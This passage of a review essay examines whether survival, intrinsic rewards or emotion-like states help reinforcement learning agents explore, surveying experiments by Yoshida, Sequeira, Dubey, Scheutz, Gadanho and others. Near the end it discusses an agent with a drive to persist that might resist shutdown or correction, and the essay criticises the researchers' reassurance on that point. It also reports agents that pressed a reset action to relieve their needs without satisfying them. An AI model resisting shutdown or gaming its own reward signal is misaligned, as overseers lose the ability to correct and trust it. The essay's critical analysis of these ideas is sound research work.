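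In another experiment, the shortest way to the food ran through a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart, so its model of that room was wrong. When rewarded only for food, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side and found food on 1.4 per cent of steps. The search found a reward that penalised places where the agent's predictions had often failed. With this reward, the agent walked around the room and found food on 9.0 per cent of steps, almost as often as the best possible agent that avoided the room.

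Sorg and colleagues then tested the same reward in a second world, where a large fan blew the agent away from the food. It raised the success rate from 3.4 to 7.8 per cent, close to the 8.1 per cent from a reward tuned for that world. So a reward that discourages the agent from going where its predictions fail can also help with a new problem, although both worlds were small and designed by the researchers.

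Engineers often give a learner shaping rewards, hints that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping rewards wouldn't have been enough for the worm-eater. Their effect fades as the agent learns, but an agent that can't remember where it has looked needs to explore for its whole life. Its internal reward has to favour behaviour that a perfect agent wouldn't need.

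### Signals that resemble appraisals

The rewards so far resemble thirst, curiosity and a dislike of confusing places, so a search might discover something like emotion by itself. According to appraisal theories in psychology, emotions arise when people evaluate how an event affects them, for instance whether it is new or pleasant and whether they can cope with it. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) built four reward terms by hand from such evaluations and found that the terms helped learning agents overcome some of their limits.

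That experiment couldn't show whether a search given no information about emotion would produce the same terms. *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Sequeira, Melo and Paiva, 2016) therefore used genetic programming, which evolves formulas. The search started with a population of reward formulas made from quantities such as how often the agent had visited a place. Agents with these rewards hunted prey on small grids. The search kept the formulas of the most successful agents and changed the others by mutation and recombination.

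Sequeira and colleagues found five useful signals in the winning formulas: the expected gain from the outside measure of success, the long-term value of an action, how the action compared with the best one available, how predictable its result was, and how new the situation was. They then used these signals as reward terms in a set of larger worlds based on Pac-Man, where the agents did better than with the outside reward alone. They also found similarities between the signals and the main dimensions of human appraisal.

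The similarity between the five signals and human appraisal is real but easy to overrate, because the researchers judged it after the search and the formulas used information that most reinforcement learning algorithms already record. Almost any learner has to track what is new, predictable or valuable, so appraisal theorists may have described general requirements of learning rather than something specific to emotion. Human appraisal also has a social dimension, and none of the five signals concerns other agents.

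Like any exploration bonus, these signals can change which action looks best without being emotion-like states. In people, an appraisal is thought to start an emotion, but Sequeira and colleagues' search found only the appraisal.

### Aspirations and habituation

People soon get used to good things and compare what they have with what they think they should have. Both habits make them less happy. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the same kind of search in 2022 to find out whether the habits help a learner. They gave agents the reward

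w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the reward from the task and the three w's are weights. Q is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, so the middle term represents habituation, because a good result counts for less once the agent expects it. ρ is an aspiration level, and the last term compares each result with it.

The agents looked for food in a grid with walls, poison and places that were hard to leave. The researchers searched for the best weights and aspiration level, and tuned the learning rate and the amount of random exploration as well. The scores are average totals of the task reward:

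| World | Task reward only | Comparison only | Comparison and habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in place and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent jumps to a random square after each meal | 383 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it can give empty squares a negative reward. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square earns −0.95, so the agent rates it below squares it has never visited and moves on. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 earns 0.1 on every empty square and will probably never find the food. It resembles Gros's survival maximiser, which stays beside the charging station.

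Comparison also helps an agent leave a place that no longer provides reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step beside some food. With a discount factor of 0.99, it learns to value staying there at 100. A second agent compares the same reward with an aspiration of 0.95, so it receives only 0.05 per step and values staying at 5. Now suppose the food disappears, both agents stay put, and the learning rate is 0.1. The second agent's estimate drops below zero, the value of an untried option, after about 50 steps. The first agent's estimate takes about 690 steps to fall by half.

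However, neither term requires a new kind of motive. For learners of this type, subtracting a fixed aspiration ρ from every reward leads to exactly the same choices as leaving the rewards alone and starting all the estimates at ρ/(1 − γ), which is 95 here. The first agent would then leave when its estimate fell from 100 to 95, which also takes about 50 steps. Dubey and colleagues concluded that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting estimates, but it can be when the aspiration is fixed.

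Habituation can be rewritten in a similar way. If Q is the estimate, R stands for everything in the reward that doesn't depend on Q, and V is the value of the best next action, the agent changes its estimate at each step by

α(R − w₂Q + γV − Q) = α(1 + w₂) × (R/(1 + w₂) + γV/(1 + w₂) − Q)

The right-hand side is ordinary learning with three changes. The rewards are scaled down, which doesn't affect the agent's choices, the learning rate α is multiplied by 1 + w₂, and the discount factor γ is divided by 1 + w₂. In the world where the food moved, the best agent had a habituation weight w₂ of 0.1. If its discount factor was 0.99, habituation lowered it to 0.9 and shortened the agent's horizon from about 100 steps to about 10.

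An agent that pursued only the task reward, with matching settings, would therefore make the same choices. This supports Doya's idea more than the idea of a separate emotional system, since the learning rate and the discount factor are two of the four settings he linked to neuromodulators. But habituation here changes both settings by the same factor throughout the agent's life, while Doya proposed that the brain adjusts them as it goes.

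The same habits can do harm. In a larger grid, where food was harder to find, some agents that used comparison alone began to avoid the food. Eating sent them back to squares they had visited many times, and each visit had made those squares look worse. These agents loitered near the food or took long detours to it. Adding habituation raised the average score in this grid from 103 to 130. In a simpler version, lowering the aspiration by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life had a similar effect.

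Comparison also didn't help when the options were nearly equal. Dubey and colleagues had agents choose repeatedly among ten slot machines with almost the same average payout. Agents with an aspiration earned no more than those without one, and their internal reward was lower throughout. When the payouts drifted constantly, agents with a fixed aspiration did worse than those with none, while agents whose aspiration rose steadily did best.

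On machines with stable and clearly different payouts, the plain agent earned 4,384, the agent with the best schedule of rising aspirations earned 4,796, and a standard rule that adds a bonus to options with uncertain payouts earned 4,876. The rule isn't designed for payouts that change during an agent's life, and the best comparison agents did better than it when payouts changed suddenly or constantly.

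### Where the objective sits

Gros was right that a bounded agent can gain from pursuing things other than survival. In the worm world, an agent rewarded mostly for variety ate hundreds of times more than one rewarded only for food. His opponents can reply that this discovery didn't require a theory of emotion. The search tried many rewards and kept the one that led to the most food, so it maximised an explicit objective throughout. The two positions are compatible in Singh and colleagues' framework, because the objective used to search for a design need not be the one the agent pursues.

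That compromise is less help to an agent already out in the world. The small robot can't go through thousands of trial lives to learn how much to value an unexplored room, so a designer has to do the search in advance. The search needn't be exhaustive. Barto (2010) describes a method that starts with a random reward and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises success. This method found high-performing rewards in the box world and the hunger-and-thirst world. The designer still needs a simulation that resembles the robot's building, or the chosen reward may not suit it.

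None of these searches could have discovered an emotion-like global state, because they covered only reward formulas and a few learning settings. To test whether such a state is useful, researchers would have to let evolution also build a lasting internal variable that can change perception and the learning rate, and compare the result with a rival design that has the same amount of memory.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, argues that fixed rewards limit how well agents can adapt, and models agents whose rewards keep evolving as their surroundings change. This is closer to how animals acquired their motives than a search that ends before the agent's life begins, but what evolves is still a reward.

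## Simulations that optimise survival and nothing else

The agents in the last section ate more when they pursued something besides food. Other simulations reward an agent only for keeping its body within limits. They are the most direct test of Gros's claim that such an agent wouldn't explore. Naoto Yoshida, now at Kyoto University, has run many of them since 2016.

### Turning survival into a reward

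Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, objected that earlier designers of survival agents had made up their rewards by hand, with no guarantee that the agents would learn to survive. Yoshida started instead from the chance that an agent will still be alive after many steps. That is a product: the chance of surviving the first step, times the chance of surviving the second, and so on. Reinforcement learning adds rewards rather than multiplying them, so Yoshida took the logarithm, which turns a product into a sum. The reward for each step is

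r = ln(chance of surviving the step)

It is zero when survival is certain and becomes more negative as the danger grows.

Yoshida tested this on a grid of nine squares with two objects, A and B. The agent can move or eat, and its battery falls by 1 point out of 100 at every step. Eating A adds 5 points, while eating B halves the agent's chance of surviving the step. The agent didn't know at first which object was food, but it learned to survive using this reward. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) extended the method to worlds with visual input, where agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable.

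The designer still has to say how the chance of survival depends on the battery. For a battery level E, Yoshida chose

P = e^(−(E − 60)²/1000)

An agent is certain to survive the step with its battery at 60 points, but has only a 20 per cent chance with a full battery. The logarithm of the survival probability is −(E − 60)²/1000, which falls in proportion to the squared distance from a set point of 60. The reward derived from survival therefore penalises a drive like Keramati and Gutkin's, and its set point comes from the survival curve Yoshida chose.

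The logarithm also makes the agent more cautious than a true survival maximiser. Suppose one choice is sure to leave the battery 30 points from the set point, where the chance of survival is 41 per cent. Another is equally likely to leave it at the set point or 45 points away, so the average chance of survival is 57 per cent. The second is better for survival, but the agent takes the first because its reward is −0.90, compared with an average of −1.01 for the second. This is consistent with Yoshida's derivation, which shows only that the total reward sets a lower bound on the logarithm of the chance of survival. Because the results of exploring are usually uncertain, this reward discourages exploring more than a reward equal to the chance of survival would.

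### Rewarding the change

In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues took several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies and compared them on an agent that had to control its own movements in detail. Keramati and Gutkin's reward, the change in the drive, performed best.

That needs explaining, because an agent that simply paid a penalty equal to its drive at every step would be aiming at much the same thing. A line of algebra shows the difference. If the drive goes from d₀ to d₁, the reward is

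d₀ − d₁ = −(1 − γ)d₁ + (d₀ − γd₁)

The first term on the right is a small penalty on the drive itself. The second has the form of a shaping reward, which gives the agent positive feedback as soon as it eats.

The two rewards also differ in whether they favour staying alive. An agent whose drive stays at 0.5, for example, might die if its drive reaches 1. If the penalty at each step equals the drive and the discount factor is 0.99, a long life brings a total penalty of about 50 and dying at once brings a penalty of 1, so the agent does best to die. If the reward is the change in drive, a long life at 0.5 brings no penalty and dying brings a penalty of 0.5, so the agent does best to stay alive.

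### A body that has to find its food

In their review, Yoshida and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Yoshida, Daikoku, Nagai and Kuniyoshi. The agent received images as well as signals from its body, and it learned to move its whole body because it couldn't get food otherwise.

The same year, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues gave a similar task to a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints (*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, 2024). It lives in a walled field with ten red and ten blue balls of food, and senses the direction and distance of the nearest ones. Its body holds two nutrients, red and blue, each with a set point of 0. Both fall by 0.00015 at every step (a twentieth of a second), and eating a ball restores 0.1 of the matching nutrient. The animal dies if either nutrient gets more than 1 unit above or below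 its set point. If it starts at its set points and never eats, it lasts about five and a half minutes.

The reward is 100 times the fall in the drive, minus small penalties for tilting the body and using the motors. The animal learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that starts with largely random actions and gradually makes the better ones more likely. It learned to walk to the food and to prefer the colour it was short of, although the reward has no terms for walking, balls or colours.

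Yoshida and colleagues then repeated an experiment that biologists do with real animals. They offered only food with a fixed, unbalanced mix of nutrients and measured how the animal compromised. Suppose it needs 10 units of each nutrient, and all the food contains twice as much red as blue. It could eat 12 units of red and 6 of blue, the closest it can get to its target. It could eat 13.3 of red and 6.7 of blue, so that its excess of red equals its shortage of blue. Or it could ignore red and eat until it has 10 units of blue, which brings 20 units of red.

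Biologists have found all three patterns in locusts. The simulated animals also produced all three, with the same reward formula but different metabolisms. The second pattern appeared when the body could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other. Different styles of feeding can therefore come from one objective in different bodies, without any difference in mood.

The tests also exposed a weakness. Every ball in a test had the same contents, whatever its colour, but the animals had stopped learning by then. When the food was mostly red nutrient, animals of the first type kept collecting blue balls to get blue nutrient and took in far too much red.

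Some homeostatic agents do things that look less like feeding. *Crafter* is an open-ended game in which a player gathers resources and fights off enemies. According to *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, an agent rewarded for homeostasis in this game learned to find food and water, attack enemies and build shelters. In a research grant report, *Development of the adaptive agent for homeostasis*, Yoshida (2024) singles out shelter-building as having no obvious link to homeostasis. Shelter was also one of Gros's examples of what an animal might gain by exploring without a goal, but in this game the reward for homeostasis was enough for the agent to learn to build one.

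### Where the exploring comes from

The agent in Gros's argument can stay in one place because its body stays the same while it does nothing. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, criticise earlier homeostatic theory for making that assumption. Their agent has to keep two resources near their set points, and it can't stand still for long because both change even when it rests. It also gets tired from moving and sleepy from staying awake. It learned to maintain both resources.

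These agents need to move to survive, but their early exploration comes from random actions, not from the survival reward. The reward only reinforces the random actions that turn out to help. The four-legged animal trained for up to 150 million steps, about 87 days of its own time, which is more than 22,000 times as long as it takes to starve.

Another reason a trained agent might explore is that it has learned to. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, propose that this can happen without a reward for novelty. They object that designers of curious agents write in a rule such as "novelty is good", so the goal never really belongs to the agent. Their alternative is a homeostatic agent with a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from step to step and serves as memory. If its surroundings keep changing during training, the agent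 should learn a way of investigating them. Horibe and Yoshida offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiment.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) tests part of this question with a simulated agent that has one need, energy, which falls by 0.05 at every step. At each step the agent can rest or try one of three feeding places. Only one place has food at any time, and trying it yields a meal 90 per cent of the time. A meal adds 0.12 energy. The food has a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step. The agent dies if its energy reaches 1 unit above or below the set point, so an agent that starts at the set point and finds no food lasts about 20 steps. An agent that picked feeding places at random would lose 0.014 per step on average and starve after about 70 steps.

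A good agent has to notice that the food has moved without overreacting to an unlucky miss. The figures above imply that after one miss at the right place, the chance that the food has moved is about 9 per cent. After two misses in a row it is 53 per cent, but the old place is still the best choice, because each of the others has a 26 per cent chance of having the food. After three it is 92 per cent, and the agent should look elsewhere. To follow this rule, the agent has to remember what it has just tried and what happened.

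Yoshida trained agents with PPO and a recurrent network, then tested them for up to 2,000 steps with their connections fixed. Agents that sensed both their energy and their own last action followed the food as it moved and survived much longer than agents that sensed only their energy. The energy-only agents could tell that they had eaten, but not where, and survived only when the food stayed in one place. An agent that also received the reward as an input learned fastest, and Yoshida used it as an upper limit on performance.

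So the survival reward can explain why a trained agent searches, as long as the agent has a suitable memory. Randomness in training explains how it learned to search. This fits Rentschler and Roberts's finding that agents with a memory can learn to seek information for reward alone. Yoshida gave no bonus for trying new places, but many versions of PPO include a small bonus for keeping choices random, and Yoshida doesn't report whether this one did.

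But the experiment doesn't answer Gros's question, which was about agents whose survival is safe. Yoshida's agent searches when the food stops coming and its survival is in danger. While it is eating regularly, it gains nothing by checking the other places, because it already knows they are empty. A better test would let an agent discover something while its survival is safe that it needs only much later, like the animal that searches the hills before a lean season. The shelters in *Crafter* come closer to this, since an agent has to build one before it can benefit from it.

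### A need for new sights

A designer could make an agent explore in good times by giving it a need for novelty, similar to the counter of unfamiliar sights that the small robot might have under Gros's emotional control. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, built an agent with such a need. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and gets a reward of up to 1 for doing so. Its need for novelty is one of three needs that grow over time. Seeing a view for the first time in an attempt relieves the need for novelty, picking something up relieves the second need, and opening or closing a door relieves the third.

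These needs did not improve exploration once Metoyer controlled for the rewards that pointed directly to the key and the door. This is evidence that turning curiosity into another bodily need will not be enough, although Metoyer tested only small grid worlds and one learning algorithm.

Metoyer also added an action that reset all three needs without satisfying them, like a robot setting its own battery gauge to full. The agents solved the key-and-door task in 2 of 80 runs with this action available and in 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second task in none of 20 runs with it and in all 20 without it.

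The agents failed even though they could have earned more reward by reaching the goal in every layout Metoyer checked. The needs start with a combined drive of 0.75, and relief is a fall in the drive, so an agent can't gain more than 0.75 from relief in an attempt, however often it presses the reset. When the reset was available, the best routes included one or two presses on the way to the goal. But the agents never learned that reaching the goal earned more, and their choices stayed close to random. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored their performance on the task in every run.

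These agents also had a task reward, so they weren't optimising survival alone. The result still matters for the argument that a stated objective is enough, because the right behaviour scored higher on this objective and a standard learner failed to find it.

### One learner for each need

An agent might also explore because its needs conflict. Yoshida and colleagues' review highlights a 2023 experiment by Dulberg and colleagues, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*. Dulberg's team compared agents that had a single learner for all their needs with agents that had several learners, each of which learned about one need and competed with the others to choose the next action. The agents with separate learners did better in complex environments, and explored as a by-product of the competition.

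Suppose the small robot has one learner for charging and another for cooling. When its motors get hot, the cooling learner takes it to a cold storeroom at the far end of the building, where the charging learner detects a second charging station. A single learner might have kept the robot at a spot near the first station that met both needs well enough. Because each need grows at its own pace, control alternates between the learners, and the robot keeps visiting places that one of them has learned little about.

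This is a good argument for a particular design, but not for emotion, because each learner still has a plain objective and none has to change how the others perceive or learn.

Another design comes closer to a global state. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which the state of an agent's body selects which policy it follows. These agents did better than both standard agents and agents that switched policies based on everything they observed, and by a wider margin in more complex environments. A low battery in such a robot could change everything it does, as Gros said emotions should. But as described, the policy depends only on the robot's current need, and nothing suggests that the new policy lasts after the battery is full or changes how fast the robot learns.

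### Order and variety

Some researchers have tried replacing set points with the more general objective of avoiding surprise. AIhub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (2020) points out that people build cities and supply them with water, food and power partly to protect themselves from unpleasant surprises, and asks whether an agent could learn useful behaviour just by preserving order.

Robohub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* describes agents that avoid unusual situations. As a result, they avoided filling the board in *Tetris* and avoided exploding fireballs in *Doom*. A simulated two-legged robot at the edge of a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, and another on a treadmill learned to jump forward, which kept it on longer.

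In all these worlds, an agent that does nothing is in danger. In a quiet building, though, the small robot could avoid surprise by parking in front of a blank wall, and it would have good reason not to look into the unexplored room. It might even meet its objective by running its battery flat, since the readings of a robot without power never change. Limits on charge and temperature would rule out the flat battery, but the robot could still spend all its spare time at the wall. An objective based on surprise therefore has the fault Gros attributed to survival, and possibly a worse one.

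Christov-Moore and colleagues describe agents with the opposite objective. These agents follow the maximum occupancy principle, which means they try to keep their future paths through the world as varied as possible. Death would end that variety, so they avoid it even though they get no reward for surviving. They go straight to food when their energy is low and explore the rest of the time.

Gros expected emotional control to produce this pattern of behaviour, but here it comes from a single explicit objective. That objective is variety, and survival is only a means to it. These agents therefore support the view that an explicit objective is enough, but not that optimising for survival is enough.

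### What the designer still decides

"Survival alone" sounds like an objective with nothing to adjust. In three of Yoshida's simulations, the designer still had a lot to decide:

| | Nine-square grid | Four-legged animal | Three feeding places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | Battery at 60 out of 100 | Both nutrients at 0 | Energy at 0 |
| Death | By chance, according to the chosen curve | More than 1 unit from either set point | More than 1 unit from the set point |
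| Other terms in the reward | None | Costs for tilting and for using the motors | Small cost for any action except resting |
| Longest episode | – | 60,000 steps | 2,000 steps |

The extra penalties can outweigh hunger, even though they look minor. An animal that is half a unit short of both nutrients loses about 0.03 in reward per step from hunger. If tilt is measured in radians, it loses about 0.05 per step by lying on its back. The animal may have discovered walking by itself, but its designers taught it to stay upright by penalising tilt.

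The weights on different needs matter too. Yoshida and colleagues trained versions of the four-legged animal that gave the blue nutrient up to 16 times as much weight as the red. As blue's weight increased, the animals gave less priority to red and moved towards the third way of feeding. On some diets, so few survived the test that the researchers left those results out. The goal of survival didn't determine how much each nutrient should count, and a poor choice of weights could kill the animal.

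The most important hidden design choice in these simulations is what happens after an agent dies. Yoshida's agents restart from a safe state and keep what they have learned, so a single learner can starve thousands of times. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal only if it can enter a state it can't recover from and no outside reset will restore it. By that definition, the agents in these simulations aren't mortal, although Horibe and Yoshida use the word for their proposed design. The simulations therefore show only that survival can be a sufficient objective for a learner that restarts after each death.

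### Agents with something to lose

Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Damasio, propose that a truly mortal agent could learn to care for others. Their argument begins with an agent whose sensors, motors and learning system are all part of the world and can all be damaged. To survive for long, it needs to keep its options open, so it should seek empowerment, the ability to influence a wide range of future situations. Other agents can increase or reduce its options, so it has to understand them. Cooperation often gives everyone more options than conflict, so helping others stay capable is useful. An agent may then come to treat a reliable partner almost as part of itself.

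The steps up to understanding other agents are plausible, but the step from understanding them to caring about them is much weaker. An agent that knows what its partner needs can use that knowledge to exploit the partner. Care also matters most when a partner has stopped being useful, and the agent then has no obvious reason to keep helping.

The experiments so far suggest that designers have to build care for others into an agent. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) describes a small simulated world modelled on a test of altruism in monkeys. Christov-Moore and colleagues report that when two agents both had to maintain homeostasis, agents that could only observe a partner's state didn't help it. They helped only when their own drive included the partner's deviation from its set points.

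Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite an agent that gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that a simulated pet could move around more, though nobody had given it a goal concerning others. But this agent was maximising the variety of situations, and its designers counted the pet's position as part of each situation, so the pet's freedom was already part of the objective.

Their proposal also includes something close to an emotion. When a mortal agent predicts that its chances of survival are getting worse and can't immediately improve them, it should enter a state they call stress, which makes its policy and its model of the world easier to revise. They suggest that a simulation could make exploration increase with stress. Such a state would outlast its trigger and change both learning and choice, as an emotion-like global state does. So these researchers start from survival, as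 Gros's opponents do, but recommend that designers build in part of what Gros wanted. They leave testing the whole framework to future work.

They acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares our priorities. That reply is hard to accept without evidence, because permanent shutdown is the clearest example of a state an agent can't recover from, and this agent's objective is to avoid such states.

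## Simulations that compare agents with and without emotion-like states

Christov-Moore and colleagues have not yet tested their stress state, but other researchers have been giving simulated agents emotion-like states since the late 1990s. Some of them compared similar agents with and without such a state in the same simulated world. The results depend heavily on what the agents without the state had to use instead.

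### Hunger as a reason to leave food alone

*Affect and Agent Control* (Scheutz and Sloman, 2001) reports an early comparison that tested hunger. Scheutz and Sloman call a state affective if its job is to start, evaluate or regulate behaviour rather than store information. For example, a signal that sends a robot to charge when its battery is low is affective, but a reading of the battery level is not. This definition is broader than that of an emotion-like global state because it covers every drive.

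The agents live on a flat surface about 800 units square. Food appears at random places and disappears after a while if no agent eats it. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or touches another agent or a hazard, and some hazards move. An agent that survives 250 steps can start to have offspring, which are copies of it.

Each agent combines the directions of nearby food and hazards to work out where to go. For the control agents, food always has the same pull. For the agents with hunger, the pull depends on how much energy they have left, so an agent that has just eaten tends to avoid food. This keeps it out of the crowd around the food, where it might collide with a rival.

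Scheutz and Sloman ran each condition ten times for 10,000 steps, starting with five agents of one kind or five of each. These are the average numbers of survivors:

| Fixed and moving hazards | Control agents alone | Hunger agents alone | Control agents in a mixed group | Hunger agents in a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of each | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| 10 of each | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
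| 30 of each | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| 50 of each | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The agents with hunger did better in every setting, and in mixed groups they nearly always drove the control agents to extinction. Their advantage shrank when food was scarcer, because an agent that looks for food only once it is hungry may start too late.

The result reversed when the agents couldn't reproduce and were scored by how long they lived or how many were left after a fixed time. The control agents then almost always did slightly better. Hunger had spread the agents out, which mainly benefited their offspring, because the offspring started life with fewer competitors nearby. This second result is the relevant one for the small robot, since a robot has no offspring.

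Adding a second need reversed the result again. When the agents had to find water as well as food, the control agents could hardly survive because they went to the nearest resource, regardless of which one they were short of. They lost to agents with hunger and thirst even without reproduction.

The comparison mostly shows that it helps an agent to know its own energy and water levels, which the control agents ignored. Keramati and Gutkin's drive uses the same information. The hunger in these agents is also a plain drive, because it fades as the agent eats and only changes how strongly food attracts the agent.

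Scheutz and Sloman also tested whether hunger would evolve. They gave agents a link between their energy level and how strongly food attracted them, started it at a random strength and let it mutate. With no hazards, populations evolved to use the link as hunger in five runs out of ten, and with 30 hazards of each kind in two out of ten. With 40 or more of each kind, all the agents with the link died out. In another version, control agents had a one-in-four chance of producing offspring with the link, and agents with the link took over. These runs show that evolution can tune a hunger mechanism once agents have the necessary parts, but the experimenters had already decided what the mechanism would connect.

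### Moods and records

Scheutz's *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents* summarises a decade of further experiments with similar agents. Some populations evolved a fear-like tendency to move away from other agents and obstacles, but none evolved an anger-like tendency to move towards them. Agents also did better in contests over food when they considered how afraid their rivals were, provided the rivals displayed their fear accurately. Agents that could plan simple routes gained too little from planning to make up for the resources it used.

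The agents that survived in the greatest numbers in these contests had no moods. They counted their wins and losses and used the count to settle who should get the next item of food. The less successful kinds included agents with an anxious or a conflict-seeking disposition. But in the comparison that Scheutz plots, those dispositions were fixed, whereas the count changed with experience. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a mood would help if it also changed with experience.

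Scheutz describes a mood of that kind for a robot that can ask people for directions. It has two variables between 0 and 1, one for positive affect, P, and one for negative affect, N. Every failure closes a fixed fraction of the gap between N and 1, every success does the same for P, and both fade over time. The robot then values an action at

(1 + P² − N²) × chance of success × benefit − cost

Suppose asking has a benefit of 10, a cost of 3 and an estimated 50 per cent chance of success, so the robot initially values it at 2. The room is noisy, and every attempt fails. If each failure closes 30 per cent of the gap and N does not fade between attempts, N is 0.66 after three failures. The value of asking is then −0.16, and the robot gives up. If each failure closes only 10 per cent of the gap, the robot gives up after ten failures.

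This mood is more like an emotion than hunger is. It outlasts its trigger, it is positive or negative, and failures at one task make the robot more pessimistic about others. Scheutz nevertheless calls it a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for an accurate record of how often each action works. A robot with such a record could start from the same 50 per cent and revise it after every attempt. By a standard rule, its estimate would fall to 33 per cent after one failure and 25 per cent after two, at which point it would stop asking. It would still be just as willing to open doors or look for a charging station.

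A mood needs less memory and computing than a full set of records, so Scheutz proposes to judge designs by dividing their performance by the resources they use. A chess program that searches many moves ahead will beat one that chooses moves by "frustration" or "pleasure", but the second might win more games per unit of computing. This is a sensible way to test whether emotions help agents with limited resources, but the ratio can mislead. A robot that does 10 hours of work on 1 unit of computing scores twice as well as one that does 50 hours on 10 units, yet most owners would prefer the second. Scheutz also acknowledges that most of the experiments used only a rough overall figure for resources and didn't separate out what the affective parts used.

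### When to decide again

Gadanho (2003), in *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task*, studied how a simulated wheeled robot chooses what to do and when to stop. The robot can avoid obstacles, follow walls or seek light, and has to learn when to do each.

The robot is in a maze with lights in two opposite corners. To get energy, it has to bump into a light, which makes energy available for a short time. It then has to turn round quickly, because only its rear sensors can collect the energy. Each light runs out after a few uses and takes time to recover, so the robot has to travel between the two. It regulates three variables: energy, freedom from collisions, and activity, which falls if the robot stands still.

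Gadanho combined the three into a well-being score, which is the robot's reward:

well-being = 0.6 × state + changes + 0.2 × predictions

The state is 1 if every variable is on target or improving. Otherwise it is negative, and its size depends on the worst shortfall. A change adds 1 when a variable returns to its target and subtracts 1 when it enters the danger zone. Lesser changes add or subtract less. A prediction is a cue that a change is coming, such as a light getting brighter. Changes and predictions count most when they concern energy and least when they concern activity.

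Suppose the robot's energy is halfway between its optimal range and zero, and still falling. The state is −0.5, so without any changes or predictions the robot's well-being is −0.3. On the step when its energy returns to the optimal range, its well-being jumps to 0.6 + 1, or 1.6. Gadanho likens this jump to happiness at reaching a target, and the opposite change to sadness at losing one.

The same changes and predictions also determine when the robot makes a new decision. Between these events it carries on with its current behaviour and learns nothing. To separate the two uses, Gadanho removed one part at a time and ran 100 trials of 3 million steps for each version. The figures are average energy levels near the end of the trials, on a scale from 0 to 1:

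| Part removed | Average energy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| State, as a reward | 0.42 |
| Changes, as a reward | 0.57 |
| Predictions, as a reward | 0.62 |
| Changes, as a signal to decide again | 0.52 |
| Predictions, as a signal to decide again | 0.00 |

Using changes and predictions as rewards made the robot learn faster but had little effect on its final performance. Predictions were essential, however, as signals to decide again. Without predictions about energy, the robot wandered round the maze and never recharged, presumably because nothing prompted it to turn round while a light was releasing energy. An earlier paper, *Emotion-triggered Learning for Autonomous Robots* (Gadanho and Hallam, 1998), had also suggested that emotions can help a robot detect which events matter for learning.

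These signals are interrupts of the kind Simon described, and they work without emotion. For example, the robot reconsiders when its light reading differs from the recent average by more than 2.5 standard deviations, unless the difference is tiny.

Gadanho's own results support the same conclusion. The original controller computed an emotional state with several dimensions from the robot's sensors and internal variables. The 2003 version replaced this with direct monitoring of the three variables. Average energy rose from 0.54 to 0.61, compared with 0.02 for a controller that chose behaviours at random. Time spent in collisions fell from 2.1 to 1.2 per cent of steps, although the robot covered somewhat less ground.

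### Adding a system of rules

In the same study, Gadanho added a second learner that stores up to 100 explicit rules, such as "if an obstacle is very close, avoid it". It creates a rule when a behaviour works particularly well, extends the rule to more situations if it keeps working and deletes it if it doesn't. When a rule applies, the robot is more likely to choose that rule's behaviour.

In the best version, a rule counted as successful if the behaviour brought a variable back to its target or out of danger. The robot's average well-being was 0.31, compared with 0.17 without rules, about zero with rules alone and −0.33 with no learning. Its average energy rose from 0.61 to 0.69. The two learners complement each other because the rules are precise but cover few situations and look only one decision ahead, while the first learner covers every situation less accurately.

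Gadanho calls the first learner the emotion system and the second the cognitive system, partly because the first rates each option as broadly good or bad, as Damasio's somatic markers do. But the first learner is a neural network trained by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action. If this counts as emotion, most reinforcement learning agents have emotions too. The experiment is better evidence for combining two kinds of memory than for adding emotion to reason.

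In the study's main test of timing, the robot with both learners made its decisions at fixed intervals, and its average energy fell to 0.09. This test does not isolate the effect of event-driven decisions. The robot learns only when it decides, so fixed intervals also filled its training with steps on which nothing had happened. A fairer control would decide at fixed intervals but learn only from the important events.

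### Modulators that keep a network active

In *A bottom-up approach to emulating emotions using neuromodulation in agents*, Parussel (2006) added artificial neuromodulators to a neural network and examined what they do. Parussel avoided the problem of labels by not calling any part of an agent an emotion.

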